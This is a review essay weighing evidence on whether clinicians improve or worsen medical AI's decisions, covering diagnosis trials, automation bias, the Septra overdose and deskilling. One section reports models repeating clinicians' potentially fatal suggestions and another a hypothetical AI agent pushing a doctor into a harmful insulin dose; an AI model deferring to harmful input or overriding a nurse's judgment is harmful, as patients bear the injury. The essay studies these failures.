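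Vaccaro and colleagues' results support the essay's main claim, with some reservations. Medical Economics reports that at least 20 of the 106 experiments were medical, so most may have had nothing to do with medicine. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task in advance so that the person and the AI each did the part they were better at. Vaccaro and colleagues call for better ways of combining people and AI rather than abandoning the idea.

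The essay's other main support is a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. This suggests that the doctor may add nothing, which would be a reason to save the doctor's time, but it doesn't show that the doctor does harm, as the essay's argument requires.

### How good the models are

On written cases, the best language models are now better than most doctors at diagnosis and at deciding what to do next. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024; published in Science in 2026) provides the most careful evidence. It reports six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models, including one on real cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In that experiment, o1 and two senior physicians each listed likely diagnoses for 79 patients,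 using the information in the record at three points in the visit. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from the AI.

| Share of cases with the exact or a very close diagnosis | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

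The published version covers 76 of these cases, with similar results. The model's lead over the better physician was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information, and had shrunk to about four points by admission. Both physicians worked from text about patients they were not treating, so they could not see or touch the patient, which Melissa Beebe and other nurses say they rely on. The study shows that the model reasons better from a record, but not who would do better at the bedside.

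In another of the experiments, o1-preview had a median score of 86% on five written cases about managing patients. In an earlier study using the same cases, doctors with their usual resources scored 34% and doctors with GPT-4 scored 41%. But Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference in how many dangerous "cannot-miss" diagnoses the model and the doctors listed at triage, a result that probably matters more for safety than most of the others.

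A few studies have tested doctors, AI and the two together on the same medical cases. The first three rows below come from a table published with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine. The last row comes from a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026).

| Task and model | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
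|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six written cases, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, five written cases, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, 302 difficult published cases, a Google model | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Diagnosis, the same six cases as in the first row, GPT-4 set up for collaboration | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |

AI alone has the highest score in every row, but the gap varies widely. The first and last rows are the most useful to compare because both studies used the same cases and scoring, and the AI alone did about equally well in each. In the first study, doctors with GPT-4 scored 16 points below the AI alone. In the last, Everett and colleagues changed how doctors and software worked together. In their trial of 70 clinicians, the doctor and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised both sets of diagnoses.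 Doctors scored 85% if they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% if they gave their own first, and neither score was statistically different from that of the AI alone.

The loss that Emanuel and his co-authors describe therefore seems to depend partly on how the software presents its advice. However, the trial was too small to show that the teams matched the AI, and no team beat it. When doctors answered first, the AI's advice raised their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%. Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's suggestions overlapped much more with the doctor's when it was given the doctor's answer first, so a second opinion of that kind is less independent than it looks.

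All of these models are old. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) points out that GPT-4, o3 and o1-preview have all had successors, and that the essay dismissed an unfavourable analysis of 83 studies because 80 of them had used older versions of ChatGPT. Newer models are stronger, so the figures above probably understate how well software can handle a written case. They are weaker evidence of how today's doctors would work with current models. The essay itself makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

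### From written cases to patients

Almost all of this evidence comes from written cases or from actors playing patients. In one study of 159 simulated consultations, specialists judged that a Google system drew out the patient's complaints well in 97% of cases, against 50% for doctors, but the doctors had to work by text chat, which they were not used to. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about AI in medicine, replied to the essay that AI's superiority in real practice "remains unproven". The essay acknowledges that AI needs more testing on real patients and attributes the shortage of such tests to the lack of rules for approving, insuring and paying for care without a doctor.

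Robert Wachter, whose book on AI in medicine the essay criticises, agrees that AI will often beat doctors when it has "a curated set of facts". His doubts are about where those facts come from and what else doctors do. He sets them out in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), alongside a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler. He cites an Oxford study in which laypeople who described a case to AI got much worse diagnoses than the AI gave from a prepared summary. Doctors' other work may be noticed only once it is gone, just as a hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may find out later that he also kept an eye on the street.

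Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople in that study were passing on somebody else's symptoms, and that a patient with the worst headache of their life would say so. They also cite a study of 461 real online visits, in which an AI system interviewed each patient and suggested treatment before a doctor took over. Reviewers preferred the AI's recommendations to the doctors', although the doctors had access to the AI's. Real visits are better evidence than any written case, but the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and nobody recorded whether the doctors had looked at the AI's advice. We therefore can't tell whether doctors who recommended something different had overridden that advice or never read it.

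Sumant Ranji, a doctor who works on the quality of care, questions what these studies measure. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he distinguishes the process of care, such as ordering the right test, from its outcome, which is whether the patient gets better. Most of the evidence for AI concerns processes, and hospitals have spent decades improving processes that turned out to have little effect on outcomes.

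Ranji's example is *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a trial in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) to work with or without a system built on GPT-4o, and followed about 9,700 patients for 14 days. The officers with AI wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed in 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other officers' patients, a difference that was not statistically significant.

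The trial fits Ranji's general point, but it isn't good evidence against the essay. Every patient in the trial saw a clinician who was free to ignore the software, so it tested the mixed arrangement that Emanuel and his co-authors expect to disappoint. Agweyu and colleagues also had a panel of doctors review 1,000 cases in which the system had raised its most serious alert. The panel rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in about 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in only about 20%, and the panel judged their response to it unjustified in 72%. Emanuel could reasonably cite these results in support of his view.

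The trial left open whether AI affects outcomes, because it was sized to detect a halving of treatment failures and could have missed a smaller effect. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the plausible effect of AI ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

In one small trial, software changed patients' treatment and improved their results. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, studied 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start insulin or adjust their dose. For eight weeks, half reported their blood sugar to a smart speaker every day and heard what dose to take next, while the other half had their usual care. The typical patient with the speaker reached the right dose in 15 days, while fewer than half of the usual-care patients had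 reached it by the end of the trial. Blood sugar was under control in 81% of the speaker group and 25% of the usual-care group, and neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

The speaker in this trial, which the essay counts in AI's favour, applied fixed rules from published guidelines rather than making its own medical judgments. Each patient's clinician had chosen the protocol and could change it, and clinicians did so for 4 of the 16 patients. The software did better because it adjusted doses 7.3 times per patient over the eight weeks, compared with 1.6 times in usual care. A doctor who sees a patient every few months can't adjust doses that often, however good the doctor's judgment is. Under Utah's draft classes this would be a directive system, and the case for letting software act first is probably strongest for routine adjustments of this kind.

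### Why clinicians reject good advice

Emanuel and his co-authors argue that doctors worsen good software's results partly because of algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a program's advice even when they know it is more accurate than their own judgment. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave it that name in 2015, after asking people to bet on either a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model forecast and make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a model's.

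The essay reports that about 75% of studies of algorithm aversion find it, and that the aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. The essay also predicts that doctors will lose skill as they rely on AI, which would leave them less able to judge when to overrule it.

Aversion can't be the whole explanation, because clinicians also accept bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review of 1,469 patient records from 2024, when the Kenyan clinics were already using AI. The software gave actively harmful advice in 115 cases, and clinicians included that advice in their final notes in 67 of them. Clinicians who distrusted all software would have kept most of it out. It seems they couldn't reliably tell good advice from bad, which is also how Vaccaro and colleagues explain the hotel reviews.

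If clinicians simply dislike algorithms, a hospital could train them to defer more often. But if they can't tell good advice from bad, that training would also lead them to accept more bad advice. In a later study, Dietvorst and his co-authors found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Giving clinicians a limited power to refuse might therefore make them more willing to follow software the rest of the time.

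### Better on average and better for this patient

The method that is right more often across many patients is also the better bet for a single patient, if nothing else is known about that patient. Clinicians have long objected that statistics describe groups, while they have to treat one person. Meehl replied that someone forced to play Russian roulette once would choose a revolver with one bullet over one with five, even though there would be no group to average over.

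The difficulty is with the words "nothing else is known". Suppose that software is right about 900 of 1,000 patients and a doctor about 800:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 750 | 150 |
| Software wrong | 50 | 50 |

If the software always decides, 900 patients get the right answer, and if the doctor always decides, 800 do. When only one of them is right, it is the software three times out of four. But a hospital that could identify the 50 patients whom only the doctor gets right, and let the doctor decide for them, would reach 950. Those patients can't be identified from averages, but they can sometimes be identified from a clinician's reason for refusing. If a nurse points to a dialysis catheter, the odds for that patient are no longer three to one in the software's favour. A bad feeling that the nurse can't explain may change the odds very little.

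The software's mistakes may cluster in unusual patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* mentions only a few recent studies in which doctors matched or beat AI, and these include studies of cases with atypical features. Averages can also hide how severe the mistakes are. The essay cites NOHARM, a test of 31 language models on 100 real requests for a specialist's advice, in which up to 22.2% of cases had recommendations that could cause severe harm. A model's scores on other medical tests only moderately predicted its safety.

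Some disagreements aren't about accuracy. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers on the Boston emergency study, has argued in Annals of Internal Medicine with the physician Parsons that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions, however accurate AI becomes. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they give doctors the job of weighing the patient's circumstances and accepting the risk. A frail patient may prefer to skip a treatment that would probably add a few months of life, because those months would be spent in hospital. Software could ask about that and take the answer into account. But if it recommends the treatment and a doctor refuses to give it because the patient doesn't want it, the software's record of correct diagnoses has no bearing on whether the doctor is right to refuse.

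## The objection that clinicians seldom catch the software's errors

The nurses' unions and Emanuel both assume that clinicians correct the software, for better or worse. A third group of critics doubts this, arguing that a clinician who is nominally in charge often approves the software's output without much scrutiny, so the check reassures people more than it protects patients.

In *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues make this argument using an ordinary appointment. An endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid and sees what looks like a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag is much less trouble for the doctor than overriding it, though it may lead to a needless biopsy. A doctor who overrides it has to document the reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool was right, the doctor has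 also delayed treatment for a cancer and may be liable.

US and European regulators and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues call the assumption behind this advice "fragile", because clinicians who are already short of time and attention would have to reliably catch the errors of complex software while caring for patients.

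The endocrinologist has at least noticed the disagreement. *Who's really in the loop?*, a Lancet viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), argues that clinicians often lack the time to question software at all, and that some harms fall on groups of patients in ways a single reviewer can't detect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the evidence by Sánchez (2026), describes a good example, Ziad Obermeyer's audit of a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm passed over many Black patients, and a doctor looking at one patient's score could not have seen the problem. In a simulation, switching to a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

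The BMJ and Lancet articles are arguments rather than measurements. The evidence comes from accidents and experiments.

### An overdose that got past every check

In July 2013 Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections, went into the children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. He was supposed to get one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, but the hospital gave him about 39. Robert Wachter, who works at UCSF, built his book *The Digital Doctor* around the case.

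The physician meant to order a single 160-milligram tablet. By Wachter's account, the ordering screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the computer multiplied 160 by the boy's weight and produced an order for 38½ tablets. The record system raised alerts, but according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), the physician reconfirmed the order and the pharmacist processed it. The system could not distinguish a serious error from a minor one. Clinicians at the hospital saw so many warnings, often about trivial matters, that they frequently dismissed them, a loss of attention known as alert fatigue.

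The order then went to a pharmacy robot, which the medical center's chief executive had introduced as a step towards "eliminating the potential for human error". According to Rough Type, the robot collected the tablets, packaged them and sent them to Garcia's floor.

Brooke Levitt, the nurse who received them, had been at the hospital for about 10 months, in her first job after nursing school. WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the dose seemed like a lot to her. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided not to. She scanned the barcode on the first packet, and the scanner confirmed that the dose was 39 pills. She thought the boy might be in some kind of research program. She unwrapped the pills, which filled half a cup, and he swallowed them. He complained of numbness and tingling just past midnight and had a major seizure some hours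 after taking the pills, but he recovered.

Wachter's chapter on Levitt, *The Nurse*, attributes her decision to automation bias, the tendency to accept software's output even when other available information contradicts it. She noticed that the dose was odd but trusted the scanner over what she saw. But the scanner could confirm only that the tablets matched the order, not that the order made sense, and it relied on the same faulty record as the robot.

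A hospital that counts its safety checks can easily overestimate how much protection they give. Suppose three checks each miss one error in ten. If they are independent, only one error in a thousand will get past all three, but if the people doing the second and third checks just accept the result of the first, one error in ten will get through.

The case is only partly an example of blind trust in software. The physician and pharmacist overrode correct alerts, and Levitt then accepted a misleading confirmation. More trust in the software at the start or less at the end would have protected Garcia. A hard stop on a dose 39 times too large would have worked whatever anyone believed, which is why critics of the human check tend to prefer limits built into the system.

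Levitt wasn't unusual. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes an incident in which pharmacy staff entered diltiazem, a heart drug, in place of Dilantin, a seizure drug. A nurse noticed that the drug cabinet's display didn't match the handwritten entry on the patient's medication record, but trusted the display.

### Doctors with a misleading chatbot

Accidents show that clinicians sometimes let errors through, but not how often. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did.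 The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and planted serious errors in three of the six for the other half.

Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. These averages include the three cases where the advice was sound. If the two groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap in reasoning scores was around 28 points on the other three.

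The trial lacked two useful comparison groups. As Sánchez points out, every physician had taken the course, so the result can't show whether training helps. Also, no group worked without AI, so the physicians with flawed advice may have done no worse than they would have alone.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu make the more basic objection that the trial shows what bad information does to doctors in general, and that a wrong textbook or a mistaken colleague might have done the same damage. Sánchez cites an experiment that gives this some support. Physicians received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label.

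The objection is a good reason to doubt that doctors are especially easily misled by machines. It does little to show that their review is a good safeguard, because a reviewer whom any confident adviser can mislead is still a poor one. It does affect the choice of remedy. Hospitals could teach scepticism about computers if excessive faith in them were the problem, but doctors who are simply bad at spotting plausible errors need another source of information to compare the advice with.

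The same group tested a remedy of that sort. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

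The ratings came from three other language models made by different developers. So the warning improved the doctors' performance by using other software to check the advice, and a hospital might ask why it shouldn't use those ratings to block doubtful advice before a doctor sees it. The planted errors may also have been easier for other models to spot than natural ones. Models trained on similar material could share a mistake, in which case the warning light would show green despite the error.

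### Explanations and citations

According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost every type of software explanation that researchers have tested changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. This is discouraging for the many people who hope that software will be easier to check if it explains itself.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a system that cites sources for its answers. Each of 46 physicians first answered 16 dermatology questions alone. They then saw the system's answer and its citations, judged whether the citations supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the physicians changed 110 of their own answers from wrong to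 right and 23 from right to wrong.

The averages don't show what happened when the system was wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the system gave a different one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that no citation supported the system, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The study's counts also imply that physicians ended up with the right answer in about a third of the cases where the system was wrong. The system was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians were right in 48 of those before seeing its answer and in 31 afterwards, so they would have done better in those cases without seeing it.

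The physicians resisted most of the wrong answers that lacked support, so they weren't deferring blindly. The effect of the citations is also less certain than it looks from the percentages, because the numbers are small and nobody assigned supportive citations at random. Wrong answers that come with a supportive source may be more plausible to begin with, and would then tempt a doctor even without the source.

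Experience seems to help people catch the software's errors. Orson Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in Nature Medicine on nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin conditions with AI. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also read its explanation. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, while medical students were more easily misled.

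However, the physicians in Xu's study deferred noticeably more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making up their own minds. Several of the systems described earlier work in that order. For instance, a nurse sees a sepsis flag before examining the patient. Asking clinicians to commit to a judgment first would probably help them catch errors, but it may have a drawback. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored slightly higher when they saw the AI's analysis first, although the difference could have been chance.

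### When the software is wrong about a scan, or says nothing

Radiologists have worked with computer aids for longer than most doctors, but they are also vulnerable to the software's errors. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written its suggestions. They made the first ten correct to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

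| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the software's suggestion was wrong. But the readings did not affect any patient's treatment, so the radiologists may have been less careful than usual.

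Software can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 scans with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases. But it shows a limit of refusal as a safeguard, because a clinician has nothing to refuse when the software flags nothing.

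These experiments contain far more errors than good software makes in practice. Total harm in a real clinic would be much lower because there would be fewer errors to miss, but each error might be harder to catch. According to a brief from AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, people monitor reliable systems poorly and become less vigilant the longer nothing goes wrong. Reviewers also get less practice at finding errors as the software improves. If software errs once in 1,000 outputs and a clinician reviews 50 in a shift, an error will turn up about once every 20 shifts.

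Results from real screening programmes are more encouraging. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two readers, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common. The trial doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught, but it shows that radiologists and AI together can do well overall even if the radiologists miss some of those mistakes.

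### Learning that the software is wrong

A clinician who misses one error might still learn from experience that a system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

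In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Given the drug: "high" / "low" patients | Average rating: "high" / "low" patients | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works equally for everyone (105 physicians) | 89% / 56% | 69.5 / 51 | 50 |
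| Drug does nothing (118 physicians) | 78% / 37% | 67.6 / 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians mostly believed the labels even after evidence from 60 patients contradicted them. In the second experiment, they also believed that an ineffective drug worked. In the first experiment, the researchers asked the physicians about their general attitude to AI and found that it made no clear difference to how they used the drug.

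The physicians may have missed the errors partly because following the labels hid the evidence. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only about three untreated patients for comparison. A hospital that always acted on its software's alerts would have the same problem, because nobody would see how the flagged patients did without treatment.

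These experiments are strong evidence that hospitals shouldn't rely on individual doctors to discover that a system is faulty, but weaker evidence about whether a doctor would notice that one patient's treatment was going wrong. The physicians knew only each patient's label and outcome, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Doctors reasonably tend to trust a classification system that their hospital has given them. The task also required them to compare recovery rates in their heads, which people do much less well than a spreadsheet.

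### Losing the skill to disagree

To reject bad advice, a clinician needs to be able to do the task without it. Deskilling is the loss of that ability after relying on software. The best-known evidence is a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopy in Poland, where four centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. According to Sánchez, the researchers examined 1,443 procedures, all done without the AI by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

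A drop of six percentage points in three months would be alarming if the AI caused it. But the study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so the patients may have differed, or the doctors may have changed their habits for other reasons.

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of procedures in the three phases. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The AI helped the less experienced group while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group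 was significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first.

The Norwegian result is somewhat more convincing than the Polish one because it comes from a planned study that tested doctors before and after they used AI, but the two don't quite contradict each other. The Polish doctors were working without AI during a period when they routinely used it for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether and had time to readjust. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. In an earlier randomised trial, much of the AI's benefit came from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less, so a loss of skill might well appear first in the detection of small polyps. Three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

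Deskilling is a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it so far is thin and conflicting. Neither study tested clinicians' ability to recognise the software's mistakes, which is the skill that matters most for refusal.

### When clinicians mislead the software

Software can also depend on the clinician. The trial by Everett and colleagues suggested that a chatbot shown a doctor's opinion first may simply repeat it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight language models. Each model first analysed a case alone, then received it again with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to still do its own analysis.

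The models became 20.4 percentage points more likely on average to include the right diagnosis when the clinician's list of diagnoses included it, though some of that gain was surely copying, and 5.4 points less likely when the list left it out. The drop varied widely by model. GPT-4o, an older model, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

The researchers also inserted harmful suggestions of the sort an inexperienced doctor might make. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that expert raters thought could kill a patient, and Gemini 3 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11%. When the researchers ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, the average rate of repeating potentially fatal suggestions fell from 32% to 5%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also helped it recover lost accuracy.

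Suppose a nurse thinks a sepsis alert is wrong, types in the reasons and asks a chatbot for a second opinion. If the chatbot agrees, it may do so only because the reasons were in its prompt. Software that drops a correct warning as soon as a clinician objects is as poor a check on errors as a tired clinician. The hospital would learn more by recording the chatbot's assessment before entering the nurse's reasons, then checking whether those reasons change the assessment.

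### What real oversight would take

Few of these critics want to remove clinicians. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that clinicians treat AI output as one contribution to a discussion about the patient rather than as a verdict to approve or reject. They would also give communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and shift liability from clinicians towards the organisations that design and deploy the software. The power to suspend addresses a problem that individual vigilance can't, since the bias Obermeyer found was visible only across thousands of patients. The proposal for discussion is harder to reconcile with their own complaint that clinicians have no time. They note that in many poorer countries, where each clinician has a great many patients, constant human oversight is unrealistic and may add to the risk.

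The law still often requires vigilance. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* explains that the European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias and be able to override them. A hospital can give clinicians the ability to override a system, but the requirement to stay alert is largely an instruction to the individual. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had just spent 20 hours on a course that taught something similar.

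Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set out what a hospital would have to provide instead, in a commentary for npj Digital Medicine. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists their four conditions:

- knowledge of the system
- time to assess what it produces
- authority to challenge its recommendations
- the practical ability to intervene

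A clinician who lacks any one of these can't do the job. Levitt could have held back the tablets, but she didn't know that the scanner was only repeating the order, and the person she might have asked was busy. Melissa Beebe had a reason to doubt the sepsis alert but believed she lacked the authority to act on it. A knowledgeable nurse with full authority may still arrive too late if the software has already changed a patient's oxygen flow.

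Meeting the conditions also adds to clinicians' workload. If a careful review takes three minutes, a doctor who receives 100 outputs a day needs five hours to review them. A hospital could give clinicians enough time by sending them far fewer outputs, but it would have to decide in advance which ones are risky enough to need a person. Giving clinicians enough knowledge is also difficult. *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* warns that continual training in digital skills adds to physicians' burdens and gives a false sense of security, because they are not software specialists.

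Meeting all four conditions may not be enough. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had some training in how chatbots fail, had more than 12 minutes for each case, and were free to ignore the advice, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. They worked from the same written cases as ChatGPT and had no patient to examine or question.

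## What the clinician at the bedside knows that the software does not

Clinicians on a ward can examine and question their patients, and nurses' unions argue that much of what clinicians learn this way never reaches the software. Researchers have tested this by recording nurses' worries and checking what then happened to the patients. They have also studied where the software's own warnings come from.

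### What reaches the record

A model that predicts sepsis or deterioration uses whatever the hospital's record system has stored. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists these inputs for the second version of Epic's sepsis model: age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' charted assessments, medicines, procedures and past use of care.

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* separates patient data that exist only because a clinician made a decision, such as an order for a non-routine test, from data that would be recorded anyway. A scheduled temperature reading gives information about the patient's body, whereas an order for a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) largely reflects what a doctor suspects.

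Other observations often go unrecorded or end up in free text that few people read. DENWIS, a Dutch score for nurses' worry, is based on observations like these. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* lists its nine indicators as breathing, circulation, rigors (shivering fits), mentation, agitation, pain, an unexpected trajectory, the patient's own feelings and the nurse's subjective observations. A monitor can partly measure breathing and circulation, but it can't detect that a man isn't recovering the way people usually do after his operation. The same commentary notes that someone having a heart attack may need emergency care despite scoring low on the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs.

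Clinicians also learn from patients and relatives. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, a study of surgical wards, found that when nurses worried about patients who later had complications, it was often because those patients said they felt worse.

The record can also show what a nurse did without showing why. *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (Rossetti, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a patient who is due insulin but whose meal hasn't arrived. Insulin without food can push blood sugar dangerously low, so the nurse correctly holds the dose and gives the patient crackers. The record shows only that the insulin is late, so an AI agent assigned to shorten hospital stays urges a junior doctor to follow the protocol. The doctor gives the insulin, and the patient's blood sugar falls to a critical level. A hospital could prevent this particular accident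 by recording when meals arrive, but someone would have to anticipate the problem first.

### How often a worried nurse is right

Many hospitals have a rapid response team, specialists whom ward staff can call when a patient is getting worse. The most common reason for calling one is that a nurse is worried. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw et al., 2015) reviewed the research on this worry and found 37 signs and symptoms behind it, grouped under ten indicators. Nurses frequently described being worried before the vital signs changed. But the studies were retrospective, so knowing that a patient later collapsed may have affected how nurses remembered their earlier worry.

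In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) avoided that problem by asking nurses to record their worry at the time. Nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic scored each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and again whenever their view changed. A score of 2 or more meant the nurse thought the patient was deteriorating. The scores stayed out of the medical record. The study covered 3,185 patients and 31,159 patient-shifts.

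The nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers who had not treated the patient and did not know the nurse's score judged whether the patient had been deteriorating and needed a doctor at the bedside. At least two of the three agreed with the nurse in 380 cases, a positive predictive value of 77%. Nurses with less than a year's experience were right 68% of the time, and more experienced nurses 79%.

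Against a harder outcome, the nurses were right much less often. A patient's chance of going to intensive care was 0.15% on an average day, 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a score of 4. Researchers describe such a change with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a score is among patients who have the outcome than among those who don't:

odds after the score = odds before the score × likelihood ratio

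The ratio was 17.8 for scores of 3 or 4 and 40.4 for a score of 4 alone. These ratios are very large, but about 94% of patients with the highest score did not go to intensive care the next day. Both results can be true because most deteriorating patients never need intensive care. A nurse's worry is therefore a good reason to call a doctor, even though it is a poor predictor of the most serious outcomes.

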